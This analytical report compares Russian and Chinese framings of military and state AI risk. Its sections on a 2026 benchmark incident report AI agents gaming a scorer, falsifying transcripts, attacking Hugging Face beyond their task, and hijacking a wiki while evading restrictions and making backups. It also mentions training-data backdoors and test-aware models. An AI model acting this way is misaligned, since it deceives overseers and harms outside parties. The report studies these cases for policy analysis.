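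Russian writers fear the same treatment from the West. Andrei Ilnitsky has written of weapons for the mass destruction of "mental activity" that threaten Russia's sovereignty as a great power. Karasev (2020), in *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability*, proposes the term "cognitive attack weapons" for tools that influence how people or machines process information. An opponent who knows how an algorithm weighs its data can choose inputs that lead it to the conclusion he wants. This is reflexive control of a machine, and it may be easier than controlling a general because an attacker with a copy of the software can practise on it.

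In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) argues that Moscow itself exercises reflexive control on a global scale, because Putin's public statements about AI as a matter of survival and sovereignty shape how other countries debate AI governance. Asmolov wants to separate the legitimate concerns of developing countries from authoritarian influence, but the wording of a speech will rarely be enough to do that, since a president who sincerely believed in the danger would make much the same statements.

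### Is a shared idea of intelligent warfare emerging?

Puranen and Kukkola address this question in the *Journal on Baltic Security*. For Russia, they used mainly military periodicals published between January 2014 and October 2024, with some foreign-policy journals, official documents and news reports. For China, they used books, academic articles and the military press from the same period. They coded the passages on AI, grouped them into themes and condensed the themes into "core assumptions" about war, seven for Russia and six for China. The table compares the main points.

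| Subject | Russian writers | Chinese writers |
|---|---|---|
| Command | AI supports the commander | People and AI together form a "hybrid intelligence" |
| Robots | They will fill the battlefield, but autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years | They are cheaper and deadlier than crewed weapons, and people will move to the rear |
| Military units | Little discussion | Changing networks of people and small machines will replace large platforms |
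| Minds | AI strengthens existing methods of information warfare | AI opens a new domain of war |
| Balance of power | AI is a cheap way to offset Western strength, and a threat if Russia falls behind | AI is a chance to leap ahead of the United States |

Puranen and Kukkola conclude that Russian and Chinese military writers do not yet share a common idea of AI, although their views are close. Both measure their countries against the United States and fear falling behind it. But the Russians mostly fit AI into theories they already had, while the Chinese expect it to change war altogether. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that Chinese writers may see more opportunity than threat because China is a rising power.

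The method is good at finding themes but less good at measuring how many people hold them, and another pair of readers might have counted five assumptions or nine. The choice of texts also affects the results. Two of the seven Russian assumptions concern nuclear deterrence and sovereignty, while none of the six Chinese ones does. Chinese scholars have written a good deal about AI and nuclear weapons, much of it in international relations journals, but a study built around the PLA's theory of how war evolves would tend to miss this work.

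### Bad data and fooled sensors

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries linked to the PLA, published between January 2024 and July 2025. For the articles, they often had only the abstract to work from. A shortage of data is a recurring complaint in this literature. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have few recordings of real air combat to train a model on. Underwater data are also scarce because sensors work poorly there. Researchers propose using simulated data or algorithms that need fewer examples.

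Data from a real war would also cause problems. Takagi found PLA Daily articles pointing out that intercepted signals arrive without labels showing, for example, whether they came from a tank or a lorry. An enemy could also use fake signals, maps and videos to mislead the PLA's AI, and two Chinese authors conclude that AI may change the fog of war without lifting it. Karasev describes a subtler attack on the training data, a "cognitive bomb" that leaves a model working normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. He also cites experiments in which tiny changes to a picture completely changed an image-recognition system's output.

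Some of the errors can occur without any enemy action. Chinese researchers worry about hallucinations, meaning confident but false output, and about mistakes so unlike human ones that a user would not think to look for them. PLA news articles warn of "information cocoons", in which officers consider only the explanations that the system offers. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that many Chinese experts fear untrustworthy systems could kill civilians, fire on their own side, or start or escalate a war.

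A commander who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning has little basis for overruling it, and may end up in charge only in name. The PLA has particular reason to worry, since it has long complained of "five incapables", a list of things its officers struggle to do, such as judging a situation and making their own decisions. Officers who cannot judge a situation are also badly placed to judge a machine's advice, even though AI looks like a remedy for their weaknesses. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College stresses that models cannot take responsibility for actions and wants clear rules on who does. Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) quotes the military scholar Wang Ronghui, who argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity.

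Other PLA writers seem fairly relaxed about handing authority to AI. Some of the writers Takagi read expect AI to first improve human decisions, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions in battle. They think it has a good chance of surpassing most commanders.

### How near these worries come to loss of control

Wang and colleagues found little in the PLA's publications about "uncontrolled AI agency" or the risk of escalation. They could not tell whether PLA writers lacked interest in these topics, discussed them only in classified journals, or left them to civilians. Takagi, however, had found that many of the PLA Daily articles from 2023 warned that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions or strike first by accident, and that operations might outpace political leaders in a crisis.

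The PLA did not necessarily lose interest between the two studies, which used different sources. Most of the 16 journals in the RAND study are technical, and their contributors write about how to make systems work. Takagi read the theory pages of a newspaper, where officers discuss what war will be like.

PLA Daily also printed the Chinese military article that comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), Rong and Hu of the National Defence University consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI on a par with humans. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargame. Rong and Hu ask whether people could supervise an AI that had surpassed them, and cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more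 intelligent one. They write that AI must be "aligned" with human values. But they conclude, more conventionally, that the first questions to address are how to work with AGI and how to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with it. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in the PLA's later writing.

In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway" (China Daily, 2026). The ministry's Chinese wording is *jishu shikong*, literally "technology out of control". Jiang also said that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could come true. But he was answering a question about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and he blamed the danger on unrestricted military use. The Russian scholars in Puranen and Kukkola's study discuss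 the ethical risks of combat AI but usually dismiss the idea of "terminator" androids.

Most of these writers describe something narrower than loss of control as safety researchers understand it. A drone that fires on its own troops because of bad data is defective, but it has no aim of its own and does not resist being switched off. Military systems have plenty of capability and opportunity to do harm, but the writers trace the harm itself to a design flaw or an enemy. Karasev's explanation is that the AI of 2020 was "weak" and could not set its own goals. That was a fair description at the time, but it fits less well since the OpenAI break-ins of 2026.

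Wang and colleagues also found no PLA articles on making military AI politically reliable, although civilian regulators test chatbots for this. They suggest that the PLA may assume its models already meet the Party's requirements. A safety researcher would want to test any such assumption, whether about a model's politics or its goals.

### Hidden missiles and short warnings

The most developed military argument is that AI could upset nuclear deterrence even if it never disobeyed anyone. Karasev starts from a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union described strategic stability as a relationship that removes the incentives for a nuclear first strike. A country has little to gain from striking first if enough of the other side's weapons would survive to hit back.

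Nuclear weapons survive a first strike largely by being hard to find. Missile silos are fixed, but launchers on lorries can move around and submarines can hide at sea. Finding them requires searching more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts could get through. AI could search this data continuously and pass the locations of launchers and submarines to precise missiles, including non-nuclear ones. The attacker would not have to destroy every weapon if its missile defences could stop the few that were left. A government that feared such an attack might fire early in a crisis, or build more weapons so that some would survive.

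Chinese scholars fear that American surveillance could find China's nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and that long-range strikes could then destroy them. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so each loss would matter more. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) traces this argument through Chinese journals. Luo Yi made it in 2019, and Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors did so in 2020. In 2025 Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao examined what American military AI means for stability between the two countries. Yet Yuan also cites a study according to which Beijing has placed sensors in the oceans and in space, eventually aiming to track American submarines around the globe, a capability that China's own scholars call destabilising.

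On the Russian side, Karasev discusses the theory that autonomous sea drones could detect nuclear submarines. He also quotes Vadim Kozyulin, who argued in 2018 that AI would allow non-strategic weapons to carry out strategic missions. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) found concern in the Russian literature that drones with AI could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. In June 2025, small drones that Ukraine had smuggled into Russia on lorries did damage bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, though the attack relied more on surprise than on AI.

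The other half of the argument concerns time. A leader who hears that missiles are on their way has minutes to decide, and faster weapons shorten that time. If an AI system gives the warning, the duty officer may be unable to find out why. Drawing partly on Zhang Dongdong's 2022 article, Yuan describes a related problem: neither side can predict what the other's opaque system will recommend, which makes a crisis harder to manage. Command systems are also targets. Some serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack on a radar in a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. American scholars have similar worries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists miscalculation by machines and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks.

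### The doubters

Karasev is a source of the argument, but in 2020 he saw "no serious evidence" that military AI would be as effective as its supporters expected. AI has improved enormously since then, which weakens his doubt about satellite images, where the data already exist. His doubt remains stronger for submarines, because no algorithm can recover a sound that the sensors missed.

He also thinks AI could make Russia's nuclear posture safer. Russia plans to be able to launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy's have landed, so a false alarm could be catastrophic. Better analysis of sensor data would reduce that danger. Putin used the story of Stanislav Petrov to make the opposite point, that an algorithm would have treated the false warning of 1983 as real. Both could be right about different systems, since the result depends on whether the machine recognises false alarms better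 than the officer does and whether anyone can still overrule it.

Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, declines to call any new technology strictly stabilising or destabilising, because the effect depends on how a state uses it and how the other side responds. China has partly supported American calls for "meaningful human control" over nuclear systems, but Stefanovich finds these calls rather cynical because the United States is itself interested in using AI in the nuclear field.

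In China, Pang Hongliang of the National Defence University doubts that autonomous weapons would make wars between great powers uncontrollable. He expects them to make wars more frequent, because governments would have less to lose by starting one. But he thinks governments could manage escalation more easily if the fighting were mainly between robots at sea or in deserts. That is plausible for a clash over a remote reef, but much less so if the robots are hunting for submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

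The dispute is hard to settle because states keep secret how well they can hide their own submarines and detect others'. The argument also holds if the fear is mistaken, because a government that wrongly believed its submarines were visible would feel the same pressure to act early as one that was right.

### What Ukraine has changed in Russian practice

Before 2022, some Russian theorists thought that manipulation and technology might largely replace armed force. Puranen and Kukkola write that the invasion of Ukraine has turned attention back to winning large conventional wars, at least for now. According to CNAS (2024), an American think tank, battlefield setbacks also led the government to centralise AI development and press civilian and military developers to work together.

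The biggest practical change is in drones. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can recognise targets itself can carry on without a link. CSIS (2026), another American think tank, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous model, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run AI software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to steer them. V2Us have also been seen selecting targets and flying in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise each other. This evidence comes from Russia's enemy, and it is hard to tell from wreckage how much a drone did without an operator. But if CSIS is right, Russia fielded such a weapon much sooner than its military scholars had expected, since they had predicted it would take 10 to 15 years.

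Nobody can recall a drone without a radio link, so in that respect the V2U meets the UN panel's wider definition of lost control. But Russian commanders give up control on purpose, and CSIS reports that they have kept developing their use of the drone despite civilian casualties.

Headquarters have changed much less. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military considers its computer vision fairly mature, at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, but rates its language processing at 1 to 3. Software that could read orders and reports is therefore still experimental, and doctrine gives AI a supporting role in command. Putin says people must make the final decision in the command post, and Russia has so far kept them there, though it has removed them from some of its weapons.

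Wang and colleagues note that most drones in the war still have human pilots, but even piloted flights produce the kind of combat data the PLA lacks. Russia, for its part, increasingly relies on Chinese technology. Puranen and Kukkola think this exchange could bring the two countries' ideas about AI in war closer together, probably on Chinese terms, though Russian military tradition and pride would hinder this.

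## How do the framings explain the same event, and do the states act on them?

A framing is an account of what is in danger, from whom, how the harm happens and what people should do about it. People with different framings can agree on the facts of an event and still draw different lessons from it. The table compares Russian and Chinese doctrine with the view of researchers who worry about loss of control.

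| | Russian doctrine | Chinese doctrine | Loss-of-control view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | The state's independence, its stability and traditional values | The Communist Party's rule first, then public order and development | People's ability to steer and stop AI systems, and in the worst case human survival |
| Source of the threat | Foreign governments and suppliers, and criminals | Hostile forces abroad, foreign export controls, careless companies and, lately, AI agents | AI systems with goals nobody intended, and developers who give them too much freedom |
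| How harm comes about | Someone cuts off a service, hides a function in it or uses it to influence Russians | Harmful content spreads, foreigners withhold technology, or an accident causes unrest | A capable system gets around its limits and resists correction |
| Remedy | Russian models and data centres, and a person who makes the final decision | Registration and testing of models, domestic chips, state monitoring | Research on how models acquire goals, tests for deception, limits on access |
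| What counts as success | Foreigners can neither switch Russia off nor shape its values | AI spreads through the economy without endangering the Party | Systems accept correction even when nobody is watching |

The same model can succeed under one framing and fail under another. For example, it may be domestic and loyal but give the approved answers only when it recognises a test.

The Chinese column is the hardest to fill in because TC260 now warns of models that do not follow instructions, while the minister of state security writes mainly about hostile foreigners.

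### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym. Each exercise in this collection requires an agent to break into a piece of software and bring back data as proof. Afterwards OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what went wrong, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these exercises started looking for ways to cheat.

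OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July one of them set up a message board that others could find. About 1,200 agents joined it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the exercises, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they organised large joint projects to deceive it. OpenAI had not built that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully without these projects. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, apparently in search of clues about the scorer. The attack wound down the next day, after many of the agents' runs had ended.

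Someone who worries about loss of control will notice the disobedience first. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some took part in experiments that might have made them fail their own exercise, because the results would help the group. They also studied how to alter the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

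On this view no enemy was involved, and the responsibility lies with the company that trained the agents and set up the test. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The remedy depends on the motive. OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions, which suggests hiding the solutions better. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and in that case hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive.

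The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their account of how the investigated agents behaved is therefore better supported than their explanation of why.

### Chinese reactions

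The Chinese press at first focused more on the aftermath of the attack. Hugging Face wanted help analysing data from the attack, but leading American models declined because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. In the state-run Global Times, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted an analyst who saw "structural flaws" in the closed American approach to AI. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), an opinion piece in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, likewise argued that closed models are not inherently safer.

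Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion before the Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped with the analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026). The headlines of Shen's *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) and Wei's article gave the model too much credit by presenting it as having ended the attack.

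These reports present the break-in as a matter of sovereignty, mainly of whose models people can rely on in an emergency. They blame American restrictions and call for openness and cooperation. The complaint has some merit, since an American company under attack could not get help from leading American models. But a model that helps every defender who asks will probably help some attackers too. The reports also say little about why the agents attacked.

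Chinese attention later moved to the agents themselves. EconoTimes describes a 29 August article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily about how defenders could spot risky behaviour when agents work together, and limit the harm. The September version of TC260's Framework includes models that break out of test environments.

On 17 September, China's Ministry of State Security issued a statement about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and filled it with more than 10,000 messages. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026), the ministry said the agents traded answers and ways around their restrictions. When the site's administrators deleted pages, the agents warned each other and created backups. The ministry said that one agent overstepping its limits might still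 be controllable, but that AI's safety boundaries are breached once many agents teach each other to evade detection.

Four days earlier, Minister Chen Yixin had published his article on the enemies who might use AI against China. The ministry's account of the wiki mentions no foreign enemy and describes something close to what safety researchers mean by loss of control. The ministry also criticised the companies involved for not promptly disclosing what they knew, and said that similar activity had reappeared on another platform within months. It recommended immediately stopping any agent that acts without authorisation, and keeping the records.

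METR also wants records, but to find out how agents come to have such aims. The ministry's advice, as Global Times reports it, was mostly about permissions and boundaries. The warning was also easy for Beijing to issue, since the agents were American.

### Russian reactions

Russian newsrooms covered the break-in quickly and mostly without reference to doctrine. On 22 July the business radio station's site, BFM.ru, published *ИИ OpenAI вышел из-под контроля и взломал серверы другой компании* ("OpenAI's AI got out of control and hacked another company's servers", 2026), which added that experts did not rule out a staged publicity stunt. Two weeks later ИноСМИ, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, ran a Bloomberg report as *Тревожный звоночек* (2026), under a headline about AI teaming up against people. In the newspaper Izvestia, Мельникова's *ИИ-модель организовала «восстание»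 и кибервзлом без команды* (2026) discussed whether a "machine uprising" had begun.

Russian readers therefore got much the same story as American ones, with some added suspicion. That suspicion was reasonable in July, when the public had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account, but it is much harder to justify now that outside researchers have gone through the agents' messages.

On 14 September, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote about AI's dangers in response to a wave of warnings from AI developers. He began by accusing the developers of insincerity. He wrote that they fear being sued for billions by the victims if an AI system in charge of a large factory or transport hub makes aircraft collide or destroys a nuclear power station. He did not believe they feared for humanity, whose destruction by AI he called a hazy prospect. The full passage is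 in Таран (2026), *«Угроза более чем реальна»*, on the website of the state broadcaster RT.

In the same post, Medvedev called the fear of an artificial mind escaping control "real". He wrote that the obvious solution was for states to agree on common principles for regulating AI, which would give everyone at least some chance of controlling its development. But he expected corporate greed to prevent this, leaving people to hope that a superintelligence would take pity on the humans who created it (Кузнецов, 2026, *Медведев заявил, что миру нужно надеяться на милость ИИ*).

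Medvedev's post deserves limited weight because he is known for provocative posts and this one was heavily ironic. Still, it goes further towards the loss-of-control view than Putin's November speech, because the AI he imagines escapes its makers' control. But he mostly blames people, specifically greedy companies. The experts RT consulted took the more conventional view that the main danger is people using the technology without checking its output.

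Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov stayed closest to doctrine. On 2 November he said that AI was increasing the threat of cyberattacks, so government agencies had to protect their digital resources better, according to РИА Новости's *Угрозы кибератак растут с развитием ИИ, заявил Песков* (2026). He was speaking about cyberattacks in general, not about Hugging Face.

A Russian official who applied the doctrine to the break-in would probably stress that an American company's software had attacked an American platform on which Sber and Yandex also publish models. He would blame OpenAI, and perhaps the US government for letting it run such tests, and recommend Russian platforms and stronger defences. This is an inference from the decrees and Putin's speeches, not a position that any of these officials took. The advice would be sound as far as it goes, but Russian AI agents on a Russian platform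 could cheat in the same way.

### A chatbot that changes votes

The loss-of-control view explains a different, hypothetical case much less well. A month before an election, millions of people in a country use a free foreign chatbot. The supplier's government wants one candidate to win and has the supplier adjust the model. The chatbot tells no lies, but when people ask about the economy, it gives more of the facts that favour that candidate.

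Such a chatbot could plausibly sway voters. In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature on experiments in which voters talked with an AI model that argued for a candidate. The conversations moved people who had favoured the other side by about ten percentage points in Canada and Poland, but much less in the United States. These figures do not measure how many votes the imagined chatbot would change, because the participants were volunteers, who differ from the general public, and the model argued openly instead of having a quiet slant.

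A loss-of-control researcher would find nothing wrong with the system itself. It does what its operators want, they can correct it whenever they like, and it has no goal of its own. Better technical alignment would only make it follow the foreign government's wishes more reliably. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) covers manipulation, but as a form of malicious use, separate from loss of control.

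Russian and Chinese officials, on the other hand, have had a name for this danger for years, as well as an agency to deal with it and the power to block the chatbot. They have difficulty deciding how much influence to restrict, because if influence on political opinion is itself the harm, even an accurate answer can count as an attack. Democratic governments that worry about foreign apps face the same difficulty, but their courts and newspapers can debate where the limit should be.

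Both concerns are reasons to measure how persuasive an AI system is. A system that is good at changing voters' minds might also be good at persuading its operators not to switch it off. A censor and a safety researcher could therefore want the same test, though they would use the result differently.

### How Russia and China differ from each other

Western writers often treat Russia and China as having one model of digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the networks, data and content used on its territory. *Constructing Digital Sovereignty in Russian and Chinese Media* (Popova, Ustyuzhantseva and Gao, 2025) tested this view using 1,864 Russian press texts from 2011 to mid-2021 and 1,033 Chinese press texts from 2012 to 2021. Software grouped keywords that tended to occur together into 15 clusters for Russia and 23 for China. The researchers sorted these clusters by whether they concerned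 politics or economics, and domestic or foreign affairs.

The most significant cluster in the Russian texts contains words such as "blocking", "social network" and "censorship". Other clusters concern replacing foreign software, and words like "war" and "attack" are common in the coverage of foreign affairs. Members of parliament appear often in the Russian texts, but scientists hardly appear at all. In the Chinese texts, the technology clusters mostly relate to trade and industry, and 104 of the 225 organisations mentioned belong to education and science. Artificial intelligence is among the three leading technology terms in the Chinese texts, while the newer technologies that stand out in the Russian texts are mainly bitcoin and blockchain.

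Popova and colleagues conclude that the Russian media emphasise security and state control, while the Chinese media emphasise technological development and competition in world markets. They also found that the press in both countries assumes that citizens cannot defend themselves against foreign companies and governments, so the state has to do it for them.

The difference is plausible but probably smaller than it looks. The Russian texts came from a large archive, while the researchers picked the Chinese ones by hand from Baidu search results and left out reprints. After Xi Jinping, the people mentioned most in the Chinese texts were Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen, so some of these articles were probably about Europe's plans for digital sovereignty, which would make them sound more economic. Chinese officials usually say "cyber sovereignty" when they mean control over content. The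 texts also predate ChatGPT, and since then Putin has talked a great deal about data centres and Chinese ministers have talked a great deal about hostile forces.

The Russian philosophers Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025) draw the contrast differently in *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*. They trace Chinese AI ethics to Confucian ideas of harmony and virtue, and Russian AI ethics to the common good and technological sovereignty. They object that foreigners see the Chinese approach as centralised yet harmonious and the Russian one as mere state control, although scientists and companies also helped shape Russia's AI ethics code.

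The other study agrees with the media study about Russia but not about China, where it emphasizes competition for world markets, which has little to do with harmony. The media study describes more accurately what people wrote. Neither study explains why Chinese regulators test chatbots for political loyalty before anything else, which has more to do with the Party than with Confucian ideas or trade.

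### Influence operations, censorship and open models

A government's actions are usually better evidence of what it fears than its speeches are. Votes at the United Nations are actions too, but a government gives up less by voting than by adopting a domestic policy that companies and citizens have to live with.

Both governments warn about AI that manipulates opinion, and other countries accuse both of using it that way. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, many of which posed as Americans. The operators had used AI to create the fictitious people behind the accounts. According to court documents, an RT editor had organised the development of the software, and an FSB officer led the group behind the operation. The Kremlin has always denied interfering in other countries' politics.

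In 2024, Microsoft reported that a group it links to the Chinese Communist Party had posted a recording on the day of Taiwan's presidential election that January. In the recording, which was probably faked with AI, the businessman Terry Gou seemed to endorse a candidate. YouTube removed it before many people had heard it. In 2023, the Chinese embassy in Washington had dismissed similar accusations as prejudice and malicious speculation.

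These early operations achieved little. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns that used its models, two of them Russian and one Chinese, and that its tools had not noticeably enlarged their audiences. That finding is more than two years old, and models have become far more persuasive since. OpenAI also has a reason to play down the harm done with its products, although it published the cases itself.

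The two governments also make counter-charges, and China's charge that the West runs fake accounts is plausible. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to turn Filipinos against Chinese vaccines, and the Pentagon acknowledged the campaign. In July 2026, an American official accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, and foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian answered that China opposes politicising technology. Chen and colleagues quote his answer in their article on the Hugging Face break-in, where readers could mistake it for a comment on the attack.

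A government that runs influence operations is hypocritical, but it may still be afraid of them. An intelligence service that manipulates foreigners knows how it is done and will expect its enemies to do the same. For this reason, Soviet theorists of reflexive control studied both how to manipulate an opponent and how to resist manipulation.

Domestic policy suggests that the fear of harmful content is real. In 2023 Russia's internet regulator launched Oculus, an AI system that searches images and videos for banned material, reportedly checking more than 200,000 images a day. Chinese developers have to spend time and money on political tests for their chatbots. Governments seldom accept such burdens for show. But fear of their own citizens explains these measures at least as well as fear of foreigners does, and the two governments rarely distinguish between these fears.

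Moscow's tolerance of Chinese models suggests that Russian officials fear the values of their opponents rather than foreign values in general.

China's release of open models is the strongest evidence that it does not always act on its stated concern about loss of control. Chen and colleagues cite Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the platform over the past year. The Chinese government cannot recall those copies. The releases fit much better with China's concern about dependence, because they weaken American suppliers.

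The American companies that warn about loss of control have a similar problem, since they keep building the systems they warn about. To its credit, OpenAI decided to let outsiders examine the July incident. But according to the Chinese ministry, the companies involved in the wiki incident did not promptly tell the public.

### Why a sincere fear can be useful

Officials can sincerely believe in a danger and also benefit from it. A government faces more dangers than it can deal with, and it tends to focus on those whose remedies suit it. Russia did lose its foreign suppliers, but its security services also want more control over networks, and its state-owned companies want money for data centres. Many people in Moscow therefore stress the danger of foreign technology. Few stress the loss of control over AI, because taking it seriously would mean restraining the domestic developers whom Putin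 wants to encourage.

A sincere fear also gives a negotiator leverage. If American diplomats believe that Beijing regards chip controls as a threat to its survival, they will expect it to demand a lot in return for any concession on AI safety. Chinese diplomats therefore have a reason to express the fear as forcefully as they can, and their sincerity makes them more convincing.

China's support for open models works in a similar way. Its media present open source as the answer to an American "AI Iron Curtain", according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). The policy has won China allies in the United States. Chen and colleagues, citing Politico, report that almost 200 Silicon Valley companies urged Washington in July 2026 not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Those companies want cheap models and may not share any of Beijing's fears.

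Foreign negotiators can learn more from what a government does when acting on its stated fear is inconvenient. The Ministry of State Security was right that late disclosure makes incidents with AI agents worse. That is also the main argument for a channel for governments to report these incidents to each other. But the ministry made the point about an American company. If a Chinese company's agents took over a foreign website and the ministry published the details just as readily, outsiders would have much better evidence that it is worried about the agents and not only about the Americans.

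## What AI rules have Russia and China proposed or rejected?

Russia and China spent years trying to write their idea of information security into international agreements before either had a policy on AI. Their AI proposals reuse much of that work. They agree on most civilian AI questions, but Russia votes against nearly every text on military AI, while China usually does not.

### The information security campaign

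Russia introduced its first UN resolution on information technology and security in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Russia has pressed ever since for binding rules on what states may do to each other through computer networks. American governments resisted, and in 2005 the United States cast the only vote against that year's version of the resolution. In 2025 all UN members agreed to create a permanent forum on the subject. The UN talks also produced a directory of contacts for cyber incidents.

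The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a regional security body that in 2006 consisted of China, Russia and four Central Asian states. In a statement that year, its leaders warned that the misuse of information technology could cause catastrophes as destructive as those caused by weapons of mass destruction. In 2009 the members signed the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security*, which lists six threats: information weapons and information war, information terrorism, cybercrime, the use of a dominant position against other states, harmful content, and natural or man-made disasters that damage networks.

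The clause on content is the hardest to reconcile with Western law. It covers information that harms the "spiritual, moral and cultural environment of other States", and an annex gives the example of "distorting the picture of the political and social system of a state". The annex does not define distortion, so the offended government could decide what counts, and might include an accurate foreign report on a rigged election. The agreement also commits the members to "non-interference in internal affairs" and lets each of them restrict, in the interests of national security, the right to seek and spread information.

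The clause on dominance has held up better. It accuses advanced states of keeping others dependent and of "embedding hidden features and functions in software and equipment" that they export. Putin's November 2026 warnings about foreign AI closely resemble it. The accusation also had some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described how the US National Security Agency intercepted exported network equipment and installed surveillance tools in it.

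Only the sixth threat can arise without hostile intent, and the agreement attributes it to disasters. None of the listed threats resembles a computer system that works against its own operators.

The agreement requires little of its members. They exchange contact details and consult about every six months, but none has to share information if doing so might harm its national interests. There are no inspections, and a member can leave with 90 days' notice.

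In May 2015, China and Russia signed an agreement that some observers called a "nonaggression pact" for cyberspace (Korzak, 2015, *The Next Level For Russia-China Cyberspace Cooperation?*). Each side promised not to launch cyberattacks on the other. They also agreed to counter technology that might "disturb public order" or "interfere with the internal affairs of the state" (Silicon UK, *China and Russia Agree Not To Hack One Another*).

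The agreement's promise not to attack evidently did not stop the hacking. Global Voices, a citizen journalism site, cites Kaspersky's count of 194 Chinese cyberattacks on Russian targets in the first seven months of 2016, compared with 72 in all of 2015. The targets included government agencies and the defence and nuclear industries. Such counts depend on which customers share their data, and it is often hard to tell whether a government ordered an attack. The clauses on public order were easier to keep because both governments already controlled content at home. An agreement on AI could have a similar problem, since a government that keeps promises requiring no change in its behaviour may not keep the others.

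### Why Western governments objected

Russia and China brought these ideas to the UN in 2011 as a draft code of conduct and submitted a new version in 2015. *Despite Cyber Agreements, Russia and China Are Not as Close*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, traces the code back to the 2009 agreement. In 2016 the two presidents issued another statement, *Joint statement between the presidents of China and Russia* (China Daily), supporting every country's right to protect its security in the information space according to "its own laws and state system".

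Western governments objected mainly on grounds of free expression. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers", and a treaty that treated harmful content as a weapon would have given international approval to censorship. They also argued that international law already applied to computer networks, and that nobody could verify a ban on information weapons, because people can use the same program to attack a network or to test their own defences.

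The last objection, which does not concern censorship, would apply equally to many of the AI treaties that Western safety researchers want.

### China's proposals for AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023. It applies several of the old clauses to AI, saying that governments should not use it to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. The initiative also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American chip controls.

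But the initiative also includes provisions that the 2009 agreement lacks. It repeats the usual demand for human control and calls on governments to test AI systems and grade them by risk. A safety researcher could support these points without accepting the clause on public opinion, so a joint text could leave that clause out.

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, without a vote and with American support. The resolution covered subjects such as training and infrastructure, on which few governments disagree. A few months earlier, China had supported an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which also passed without a vote.

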